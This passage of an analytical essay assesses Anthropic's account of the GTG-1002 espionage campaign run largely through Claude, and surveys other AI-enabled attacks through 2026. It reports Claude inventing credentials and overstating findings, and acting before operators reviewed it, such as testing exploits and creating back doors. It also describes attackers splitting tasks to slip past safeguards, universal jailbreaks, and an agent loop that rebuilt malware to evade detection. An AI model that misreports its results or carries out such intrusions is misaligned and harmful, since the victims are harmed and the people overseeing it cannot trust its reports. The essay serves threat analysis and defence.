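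The Stack recalled an earlier overclaim by Anthropic. In 2024 the company's head of security, Jason Clinton, wrote that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. Heelan, who later ran the experiment with o3, pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience. The exchange is a good reason to want evidence for Anthropic's claims about what its models can do.

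On 26 November 2025, Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee cited Anthropic's findings when they called the hearing, as shown in the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). They had asked for the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), but Graham appeared instead. He testified under oath, which adds some weight to his account. No member asked him to name a victim, release the indicators or explain how Anthropic had confirmed the intrusions.

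Some members made claims that went beyond the evidence. Magaziner said China had attacked American organisations, but neither Graham nor Anthropic's report identified any victim as American. Graham's written statement mentioned "foreign governments and global companies". The other witnesses offered no separate evidence of the campaign. Royal Hansen of Google referred to the attack "described by Anthropic", and the investor Michael Coates cited the company's post in his written statement. The hearing shows that people in Washington took the report seriously, but it does not independently confirm the report.

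Anthropic disclosed more about a later case. Its September 2026 report described a Russian espionage group, named the group's malware and included a section for indicators of compromise. It also noted that Microsoft had published a report in July on one of the methods the group used to steal data and deliver malware. Readers can compare the two companies' accounts of that method, the kind of check Beaumont and the other critics wanted in November 2025.

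### Regulatory capture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's motives. When Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the campaign, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules written in their own favour. He accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open models for years.

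The report is an odd choice for a campaign to restrict open models. Anthropic proposed no law in it and did not mention open models, and the attackers misused a closed model. Someone who wanted such restrictions could still cite the case, since Anthropic was able to ban the attackers only because it controls access to Claude, and nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded a model.

Graham made a similar argument about Chinese models, telling Congress that Anthropic could detect the attackers because they had to use an American system, and that attacks using equally good Chinese models would be much harder to see. He asked Congress to keep the limits on chip exports, give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis and improve the sharing of threat information. He also recommended light transparency rules for the largest developers. He did not ask for restrictions on open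 models, but limits on chips would hold back Chinese competitors, some of which release their models openly. LeCun was therefore right that Anthropic would use the case to argue for policies that could benefit it, but wrong about which policies.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. It was worth $183 billion at the time, according to Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, and its report recommends using AI, including Claude, for defence. But the story was also embarrassing. The company admitted that spies had used its product to break into government agencies, and Graham conceded that they had got around its safeguards for up to two weeks. Anthropic seems much more likely to have exaggerated the story than to have invented it. If it did exaggerate, it was probably about how much Claude had done on its own, because that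 was what made the campaign news.

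## How autonomous was the September 2025 campaign?

Most of the dispute over the campaign has been about Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic inferred this figure from "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", but did not explain how it combined these or what it counted as a unit of work.

Anthropic's full report also words the two shares differently. It attributes 80–90% of "all tactical work" to Claude and 10–20% of "total effort" to the human operators. The two ranges add up to 100%, so the company presumably meant the same quantity both times. But tactical work would exclude choosing the targets and building the attack framework, while total effort should include both. People who repeat the estimate often drop the word "tactical". *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, gives the figure as 80–90% of "the work".

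Anthropic could see only how people used Claude, so it would have missed anything the operators did without it, such as testing a stolen password by hand. Its estimate is therefore more likely to understate the human share of the work than to overstate it.

Anthropic also argued that the pace of the attack, at times several operations per second, proved that an autonomous model was at work and not a person using an assistant. The pace does show that a machine was issuing the commands, since nobody can type that fast, but an ordinary network scanner is faster still and makes no decisions. The company's other argument was that Claude took in far more text than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen data and not explaining things to a reader. This is also weak evidence, because asking for a one-page summary of a thousand pages produces the same imbalance, and Claude did write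 summaries for the operators.

### Hours of Claude, minutes of people

Two worked examples in Anthropic's report are more informative than the headline figure. Each lists what Claude and the operator did and roughly how long each of them took. The last column below is calculated from those times.

| | Claude | Operator | Operator's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% |
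| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% |

The ranges in the last column are wide because they combine opposite extremes. The 0.8% comes from a two-minute review and four hours of Claude's work, and the 14% from a ten-minute review and one hour of work. If longer jobs got longer reviews, the operator's share was 3–5% in both examples.

Claude's share of the time was therefore at least 86% and probably about 95%. Anthropic's estimate of 80–90%, which critics found hard to believe, may be lower because it includes human work outside these two tasks, such as starting each attack and persuading Claude to cooperate. The examples may also overstate Claude's share, since both describe attacks that worked.

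Neither example includes the time it took to build the framework. Suppose Claude worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets (300 hours) and two programmers had each spent four 40-hour weeks building the framework (320 hours). People would then have done slightly more than half of the work. In the group's next campaign, with the framework already built, the human share would drop to a few per cent, although Claude would be doing the same work as before.

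Claude's share of the work depends on what is counted. Two requests per second for an hour would be 7,200 actions, so with five human approvals, Claude would account for more than 99.9% of the total. Another measure is the time people would have needed to do Claude's part. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that it would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time", which would make the operators' few minutes a tiny share. The 80–90% figure is a reasonable guess at Claude's share of the hands-on effort once the framework was running, but it isn't a measurement.

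### What the operators decided

The operators chose the targets and approved the break-ins, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data. *BlueSTAR*, citing Anthropic, reports four to six human decision points. That makes sense only as a count per target, because the decisions listed above already number four and the group had about 30 targets.

By this description, the operators kept the authority to make decisions. Anthropic contrasted the campaign with the extortion operation it had reported in August 2025, in which people directed the attack throughout and stepped in much more often.

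In the worked examples, however, Claude took some serious steps before anyone reviewed them. It tested its exploit on the live target and received a callback confirming that it worked before an operator approved the exploitation. In the database example, it also created a back door account before the review, which could have revealed the intrusion to a defender who noticed the unfamiliar account.

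Claude had also downloaded the results to a "local system" before the operator approved which data to take. Anthropic did not specify whose system this was. If it belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network, and the operator was only deciding what to keep.

The account of stolen credentials is also ambiguous. In one passage, the operators authorised the use of credentials for lateral movement in general. In another, they reviewed the credentials but had to authorise access only when a system was particularly sensitive. If the second passage is right, Claude moved between most machines on its own judgement.

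None of this proves that Claude exceeded its instructions. The operators may have ordered a back door in advance, in which case the decision was still theirs. Anthropic wrote repeatedly that the attackers "directed" Claude to do things independently, which suggests that they gave broad orders and left Claude a lot of discretion in carrying them out.

It is harder to tell how much control the approvals gave the operators. An operator can read a short report and its recommendation in two to ten minutes but cannot repeat hours of analysis. The operator also depended on what Claude had put in the report. The most useful missing number is how often the operators rejected a request. If they rejected half, they were steering the campaign, even if the reviews took them little time.

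### Invented results

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to validate every result carefully, which it called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Reviews of a few minutes seem too short for the operators to have validated everything carefully. Software may have done much of the checking, which would partly explain the short reviews. A login either works or fails, and a callback shows that an exploit ran, so the framework could catch many false claims without a person. But these tests can't show whether a document is secret or already public. If the operators checked all such claims themselves, they probably spent more time than the examples suggest; otherwise, some of the intelligence they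 passed on was worthless.

The errors also mean that the 80–90% estimate of Claude's share of the work doesn't measure its share of the results. If work is counted in requests, a hundred attempts to log in with an invented password count as a hundred pieces of work. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, so much of what Claude did achieved nothing. A skilled human team might have dropped bad leads sooner and issued far fewer commands.

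### Would a script have scored as high?

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get more out of these models than everybody else. In comments to the technology site Ars Technica, he asked why the models "give these attackers what they want 90% of the time" when other users had to put up with flattery, stonewalling and nonsense. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeated the remark.

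The 90% is the share of the work that Claude did, but Tentler treated it as a success rate. Claude could do 90% of the work and still do much of it badly. It invented credentials, which suggests that the attackers had the same trouble with it as other users.

The evidence on refusals is against him. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found one for every system it had tested. They were often much easier to find for subjects other than biological weapons, which companies guard most closely. A well-funded spy agency could presumably find them too.

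Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, made a better objection in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She called the operation a hybrid in which the AI worked under human direction. She doubted the 90% figure because it is difficult to link the phases of a complex attack without people checking the results. To her, the operation looked more like "advanced automation than true autonomy", and she thought existing frameworks and scripts could have been about as efficient.

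Older software can match Claude in the share of an attack it executes itself. The NotPetya worm performed 100% of its own actions once released, so a high percentage does not distinguish an AI agent from a worm.

Using Claude took less human time than using a script would have. A script could do the first six of the nine steps in the database example, from logging in and mapping the tables to adding the back door and downloading the results, at least for a type of database its author had prepared for. The last three steps were judging what the data was worth to an intelligence service, sorting it, and writing a summary, which all require reading that people used to do. The operators could have scripted almost all the commands and still faced days of reading stolen tables, but with Claude they spent 5 to 20 minutes. Claude also saves time on exploitation, because a script can run a ready-made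 exploit against a known flaw but cannot research an unfamiliar one and write code to suit the target. Nobody has published a trial of a scripted framework against comparable targets, so the size of the saving is unknown.

Anthropic's own description of the framework lends some support to Mitrokotsa's view. It first presents Claude as the orchestrator that splits an attack into tasks, but in the next paragraph calls it an "execution engine within a larger automated system", whose own logic tracks the attack and manages the move between phases. Logs of the campaign would settle whether ordinary code decided when reconnaissance was finished. If it did, some of the model's apparent autonomy was the work of the people who wrote that code.

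Public tools of this kind existed by then. One, Hexstrike, lets AI agents run more than 150 security programs, but heise online noted that it still needed a lot of human intervention and expertise.

Seun Ajao, who teaches data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that the story was plausible but probably overstated, since state-backed groups had automated parts of their work for years. He found it credible that the attackers had split up tasks to get around safeguards, that the AI had reported false findings and that the success rate was low, all of which would be odd details to include in an advertisement.

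Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia and New York University, agreed with the sceptics about the attacks themselves, which he told Live Science were "trivial and not scary". He was worried that the AI had done most of the orchestration, which means deciding what to do next and linking the steps together. He compared the campaign to "hello world", the simple program that beginners write first to check that a programming language works.

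Anthropic's later analysis supports his point about triviality. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, to compare the malicious users the company had banned. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques. Dozens of users rated medium risk had each used about as many, and some low-risk users had used more. The researchers still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it had used an agent to chain the techniques together. According to the paper, the agent decided in real time what to do and which data to collect.

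The score does not independently confirm that, because it includes Anthropic's own judgement of Claude's role. It is the sum of ratings for the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact. Guru and colleagues also pointed out that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack by itself. The count of 30 techniques therefore leaves out this linking, the one feature that was supposed to be new.

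Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, told TechRadar that the attackers seemed to have used existing tools and replaced the person who normally runs them with an agent. He thought defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to react. Both camps could accept this description. Mitrokotsa and Wilkes disagree more about whether replacing that person counts as "autonomy" than about what happened.

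### The campaign on a scale of autonomy

Several scales exist for this purpose, most of them modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, published one for security tools three months before Anthropic detected the campaign:

- Level 0: no tools at all, which he considered practically impossible.
- Level 1: tools such as Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made exploits, with a person making every decision.
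- Level 2: an AI system suggests a plan and a person carries it out.
- Level 3: the system carries out whole attack sequences in well-defined situations, and people deal with unusual cases and check the results.
- Level 4: the system handles the entire job with very little human intervention.
- Level 5: the system does everything under all conditions. He knew of no such system.

Mayoral-Vilches added a rule that a system can be rated no higher than Level 3 if it requires a human click at any point. GTG-1002's framework waited for human approval before breaking in, so it belongs at Level 3. But the rule is less strict than it sounds. He described his own team's product as working towards Level 4, although a human supervisor oversees its choices.

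*AI Malware*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells information about security threats, rates attackers' use of AI on a five-level scale. It puts the campaign at Level 4, which covers frameworks that plan several steps and use tools with a person in the loop. The campaign was the only case at that level, and Recorded Future called it "highly contested". Level 5 requires an attack with no human oversight. The campaign also reasonably fits the level just below full autonomy on a general scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). At that level, the AI drives the work and a person gives guidance and feedback.

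The trouble with a single level is that Claude had much more freedom at some steps than at others. A ten-level scale by Parasuraman and colleagues, which is older than the driving levels, works better because it can be applied to one decision at a time. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) quotes it. At level 1 a person makes all decisions and takes all actions. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then has to inform the person. Anthropic's account of the campaign suggests the following levels:

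| Decision | What happened | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Operators entered it | 1 |
| Reconnaissance | Claude acted, then reported | 7 |
| Testing the exploit on the target | Claude acted, then reported | 7 |
| Breaking in | An operator approved | 5 |
| Entering sensitive systems with stolen credentials | An operator approved | 5 |
| Entering other systems with stolen credentials | Unclear whether it needed approval | 5 or 7 |
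| Creating a back door | Claude acted before the review | 7 |
| Final selection of data | An operator approved | 5 |

The scores of 7 for the exploit test and the back door are based on the assumption that nobody had specifically ordered these steps. Even on that assumption, no decision in the table reaches the top of the scale. The choice of victim, which mattered most to the targeted organisations, is at the bottom.

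### What the models could do alone

*Defining AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy, how independently an agent acts, from capability, how well it performs. ChaosGPT, for instance, had a lot of autonomy and very little capability. Capability tests cannot establish how much freedom GTG-1002 gave Claude, but they can show whether Anthropic's account is plausible.

AISI tested models released up to October 2025. By mid-2025, the best models succeeded half the time at cyber tasks that would take an expert more than an hour, up from less than ten minutes in early 2023. But models still struggled with realistic attacks that had several stages. In one simulated network, an agent had to find nine "flags", short pieces of text that prove it has completed a stage. AISI published results for the first three. Models were getting better at finding the easiest of these, but their success rates on the other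 two remained low, even though AISI scored each flag in isolation.

Sceptics in 2023 had doubted that AI could reliably complete tasks with many steps, and unreliability on such tasks was still a serious handicap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. An attack that takes an expert 20 hours is equivalent in length to 75 such tasks. If a single failure ended the attack, the model would complete about one attempt in 19 million. If it had three independent tries at each task, it would complete about 55% of attempts.

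The 55% is too optimistic because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts are not independent. Retrying also helps only if the failure is detected. In GTG-1002's campaign, callbacks and failed logins could reveal failures in some tasks, and the operators could notice them at the approval points. An invented success is worse than an ordinary failure because nobody knows to retry.

AISI built a simulated attack of about that length, called "The Last Ones". The agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a company network, which takes 32 steps, including reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft and lateral movement. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI grouped the steps into nine milestones and let agents process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The agents used Kali Linux, a free operating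 system that comes with many hacking tools. GTG-1002 also used Kali Linux, according to Guru and colleagues, so the test is an unusually close match for the campaign.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex (2025) | None | No more than 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (2026) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
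| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (2026) | 6 of 10 | Not stated |

The results for the first version of Mythos Preview and the earlier models come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). It gives no separate averages for the 2025 models in its text, but Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16, so none of them can have averaged more.

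No 2025 model in AISI's test could therefore run a whole attack of this kind alone, but Anthropic's account does not require that. The operators divided each attack into stretches of a few hours, checked the results in between, and still failed against most of their targets. AISI's results are consistent with Anthropic's claim that Claude did a large share of the execution while people made the main decisions. They would have been good evidence against a claim that Claude broke into 30 organisations with no human help, but Anthropic did not claim that.

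The comparison is imperfect because the campaign was harder than AISI's tests in some ways and easier in others. AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the agent began with access to the network. GTG-1002's targets were real organisations, and Claude had to get in first. But the group could try about 30 organisations and hundreds of services, and needed only a few of them to be weak. Its framework may also have been better than the fairly standard agents in the tests. In a separate experiment, AISI raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points by improving its scaffolding.

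The 2026 results changed the reason for keeping people in the loop. The newer version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack involving industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that simple hacking exercises may be close to losing their value as tests, and researchers at both RAND and AISI want future ones to include active defenders. An attacker may still need experts to keep an agent from being noticed on a well-guarded network. But by mid-2026, the human approvals that GTG-1002 probably needed in 2025 had become largely optional for attacks on poorly guarded networks. A spy agency might still want them because breaking into the wrong ministry can cause a diplomatic crisis, but an ordinary criminal has much less reason to wait for a person's approval.

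## Was that campaign typical of how attackers use AI?

GTG-1002's campaign was not typical of 2025. Most of the attackers whose use of AI became public that year asked a model for information, phishing emails or code, and did the hacking themselves. By the summer of 2026, criminals, a Russian espionage group and a lone activist were running attacks in much the same way as GTG-1002, although people still made the decisions that the attackers cared about most. Nobody knows what share of attacks works like this, because most of the evidence comes from AI companies describing the misuse they caught.

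### Five state groups ask for help

The first detailed accounts of how attackers use AI were Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published on the same day in February 2024. They covered five state-backed groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia.

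The Russian group, a military intelligence unit that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, asked about satellite communications and radar and wanted help with simple scripts. The North Koreans drafted phishing emails and looked up a published flaw in a Microsoft tool. The Iranians asked how to disable antivirus software. One of the Chinese groups asked about commands to use after breaking in. The other Chinese group used the model much like a search engine, and the model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious.

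In all of these cases the groups used the model for advice or to write code. Microsoft described AI as "another productivity tool" for them and had found no significant attack that used the models it monitored. OpenAI had judged from earlier tests with outside experts that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited help beyond what ordinary hacking tools already offered, and the five groups' behaviour was consistent with that. Microsoft was tracking 160 state groups at the time and chose these five as good examples, so five is not a count of all the groups that used AI.

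Google found much the same during 2024. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused its Gemini chatbot, according to TechTarget, but had not found new techniques or vulnerabilities with it. In January 2025, Computer Weekly reported, Google's researchers wrote that AI was not yet the "game-changer" people sometimes made it out to be. They compared its value to skilled attackers with that of Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence work, later said that attackers had mostly gained productivity from AI.

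The GTG-2002 extortion case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025, did not fit this pattern. A criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude ran commands on the victims' networks, collected credentials and helped choose what to steal. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude suggested how much to demand, based on the victims' financial records, and wrote the ransom notes.

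GTG-1002 was therefore not the first known attack in which Claude was the operator, though people had kept GTG-2002 under much closer direction.

### Malware that asks a model for commands

Other attackers used a model from within their malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Google found Forest Blizzard, which it calls APT28, using a new program of this kind against Ukraine. Ukraine's cyber-response team calls the program LameHug, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. News reports in February 2024 had described the same group asking a chatbot about radar.

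LameHug looks like a program for generating images. While the victim types descriptions of pictures, it sends requests to Qwen, a Chinese AI model available through the model-sharing website Hugging Face. One request is for Windows commands that list the computer's hardware, running programs and network details. Another is for commands that copy documents from the user's folders. LameHug runs the commands it receives without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

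This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation, but the model's part was small. LameHug's developers had decided what to steal, and Qwen only generated the commands. It never received their output, so it could not react if one failed. LameHug is not an AI agent in the sense used here, and an ordinary script could have done the same job. The attackers probably gained some concealment, because the commands were not in the malware itself, where security software might have recognised them.

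PromptLock was more ambitious but has no known victims. It uses an AI model to write scripts that search a computer, copy its files and encrypt them. The security company ESET found it in August 2025 and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University had written it as an experiment, so it shows that such ransomware is possible but should not count as a case of criminals using it.

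Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five kinds of AI-related malware for 2025 and had seen three of them, including LameHug, in real operations. One of these three only contained text meant to confuse AI-based security tools. The other two were PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX. PROMPTFLUX's author wanted Gemini to keep rewriting the program so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and one version prompted Gemini for a complete rewrite every hour. But parts of PROMPTFLUX were unfinished, and as it stood it could not break into anything.

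Google published this list on 5 November 2025, eight days before Anthropic described GTG-1002. The same publication describes a group with suspected links to China that used Gemini at almost every stage of an intrusion, including lateral movement and data exfiltration. The group wanted help with cloud systems it did not know well. Google described requests for research, technical support and commands, but did not describe Gemini running anything on a victim's network. A list of the attack stages that involved AI would look nearly the same for this group as for GTG-1002, even though this group used AI for advice and GTG-1002 used it to carry out the attacks.

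Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that, by the end of 2025, state groups had come to depend on language models for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. It had not yet seen any of them achieve a breakthrough with AI.

### What 832 banned accounts wanted

Companies publish the cases they find interesting, so even a long list of cases is weak evidence of how typical attackers use AI. The study by Guru and colleagues at Anthropic is better evidence. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes both GTG-2002 and GTG-1002.

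Anthropic found the accounts through automatic checks and its own investigations. The researchers left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to show which techniques the user had wanted help with. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observations.

| What the user wanted from Claude | Share of accounts |
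|---|---|
| Help avoiding or disabling defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Help developing capabilities, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Help disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Help collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Help with lateral movement | 6.5% |

The 6.5% is 54 accounts. Fewer than 12 accounts, or at most one in 75, used Claude with services such as SSH, which let a person control one computer from another. The GTG-1002 spies used it with SSH, so they were unusual even among people Anthropic had caught attacking or preparing to attack somebody.

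More than half of the users wanted help collecting data, which also happens late in an attack. Many of them probably had Claude write data-stealing malware that they would use themselves, since the researchers found that work inside a live network was much rarer than preparation for it.

About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, the same agentic tool that GTG-1002 used. Claude Code can write malware for later use or run commands on a victim's server, and most of these users seem to have wanted the malware. Counting everyone who uses an agentic tool would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of attacks that AI itself carries out.

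### Did attackers become more dangerous within a year?

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This increase is the study's most alarming result, but it is harder to interpret than the others.

The researchers added three ratings, for the user, the model's contribution and the impact, rather than multiplying them as many risk formulas do. Multiplication gives a score of zero if any rating is zero, and they wanted to catch cases that are dangerous in only some respects. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who plays with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that could spread like a worm. The user has no harmful intent, so multiplication would give zero, but the sum is still substantial. Adding makes sense for a company deciding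 which accounts to look at first, but it also means that an account can score well above zero even if its owner never attacked anybody.

Part of the rise probably reflects a change in what attackers did. In the second half of the year, requests for help finding the accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and those for help with automatic data theft rose by 6.2%. Malware development and other preparation fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. The researchers saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude during live attacks.

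These shifts are small compared with an increase of 23 percentage points. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, the most common techniques hardly changed, and lateral movement stayed rare.

The researchers acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If the true mix of users had not changed, a riskier account's chance of ending up in the study, relative to a low-risk account's, would have had to grow by a factor of about two and a half to produce the whole rise. That would be a big improvement in half a year, but Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 early in the second half and then improved its classifiers to catch that kind of activity. If investigators also began keeping fuller records of serious cases, more of those cases would have met the study's requirement for detail.

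Better models may also explain some of the increase. Anthropic released stronger versions of Claude during the year, and the score includes the model's contribution. A user who made identical requests in both halves of the year might have scored higher in the second because Claude gave more effective help. The danger probably did rise, but by less than the two percentages suggest.

### Spies, extortionists and an activist

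In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, involved suspected state groups, criminals and political activists. Some attackers had built their own attack frameworks, while others had downloaded public ones such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same scaffolding. In all the cyber cases, the attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models rather than Claude Mythos.

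GTG-20006 was a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic linked it to the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, and said it targeted more than 20 organisations: ministries, embassies, defence bodies, think tanks and makers of military drones, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI workflows registered web addresses for phishing, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials, moved through networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

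The most novel part was a loop that kept the group's malware hidden:

1. AI agents checked whether security products recognised any of the malware in use.
2. If one did, the agents changed the code and rebuilt the program.
3. They repeated this until the products no longer raised an alarm.
4. They placed the new version on a server, ready for the next victim.

Defenders normally slow a spy down by learning to recognise the spy's tools, because building new ones takes skilled people and time. The loop reduced the need for both. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could "at least in theory" get past new defences faster than anyone could put them in place. The caution is appropriate, because software that recognises malware is one defence among several, and defenders may still detect a rebuilt program by what it does on the network.

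People kept a good deal of control over GTG-20006. According to Anthropic, a person made each targeting decision, and the operators otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the workflows' instructions. But some scheduled jobs stole data with no human involvement while they ran. They renewed stolen login tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password, and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

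GTG-50014 consisted of several clusters of criminals whom Anthropic suspected of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Working keys then gave access to company systems, much as the unencrypted passwords had at Equifax.

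Another affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In a third breach, the attacker used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

These operators usually gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential gave access to, and let it examine the system, write scripts and try again until it succeeded. They often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. They controlled Claude much less closely than GTG-1002's operators did.

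The criminals still made the decisions about money, such as whom to extort and what to sell. Anthropic wrote that people in its cases generally remained heavily involved in choosing targets too. But criminals like these may not do much choosing, because if a search of 1.8 million apps turns up a working key, the key's owner becomes the victim.

Claude's role also varied within GTG-50014. In one breach of a software company, Claude acted more like an assistant than like the agents that ran for 34 hours. It mainly helped the criminal understand the company's programming interfaces, create tokens with more privileges and build tools for copying data in bulk.

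### One person with stolen keys

The activist, GTG-50029, is the best evidence that the method no longer required an organisation. Working alone, this French speaker attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist paid nothing for Claude.

With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit created a rogue administrator account on at least four sites. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets, while GTG-1002 got into a handful of about 30. The comparison shows how much one person could do, but not that the activist was a better hacker than a state agency, because a small party's website is presumably much easier to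 break into than a large technology company.

An espionage group in China, GTG-10007, included two undergraduates. The group's agents searched network devices and security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Models often report flaws that do not exist, but the group tested its findings on copies of the products and confirmed several. The AI workflows examined targets worldwide, but people carried out intrusions themselves only against victims inside China.

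Anthropic warned that all of these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones. This is consistent with its claim about every class of attacker, which requires only one example from each class. Typical criminals in 2026 may still have been asking Claude to fix faulty scripts. Anthropic also wrote that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, so the most autonomous attacks were not necessarily the worst.

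### What Google and the FBI found

Anthropic's findings would be weak evidence of a general change if other organisations saw nothing similar. Google is the most useful source for checking this because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Mandiant examines the attacked systems, whereas Anthropic sees mostly what attackers type into Claude.

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated a suspected criminal who had taken over an organisation's cloud systems and installed a team of AI agents there, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In less than six hours, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a file of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations. The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, corrected their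 own errors and switched between internet addresses without help. Their traffic came from the first victim's legitimate addresses, which made it look harmless.

This closely resembles GTG-50014 and is the best independent support for Anthropic's account, because it comes from a different company that saw a different attack from the other end. Google also caught a group with suspected links to China using two public agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an Asian cybersecurity platform, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Hexstrike kept a running record of the target's exposed systems and chose its next tool based on what it had found.

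In the same publication, from May 2026, Google wrote that attackers, like everybody else, still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting. By September its chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought it safe to assume that every attacker was using AI "in some capacity" (ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). Both statements are plausible, because almost all attackers had come to use AI but only some let it run the attack.

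Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing servers. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no record of their requests and had to judge from the code whether they had used AI. The exploit contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code.

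In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, while Anthropic described attacks that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. The apparent disagreement may be mostly about definitions, because an attack with minimal human input is not fully autonomous. The two companies were also looking at different attackers.

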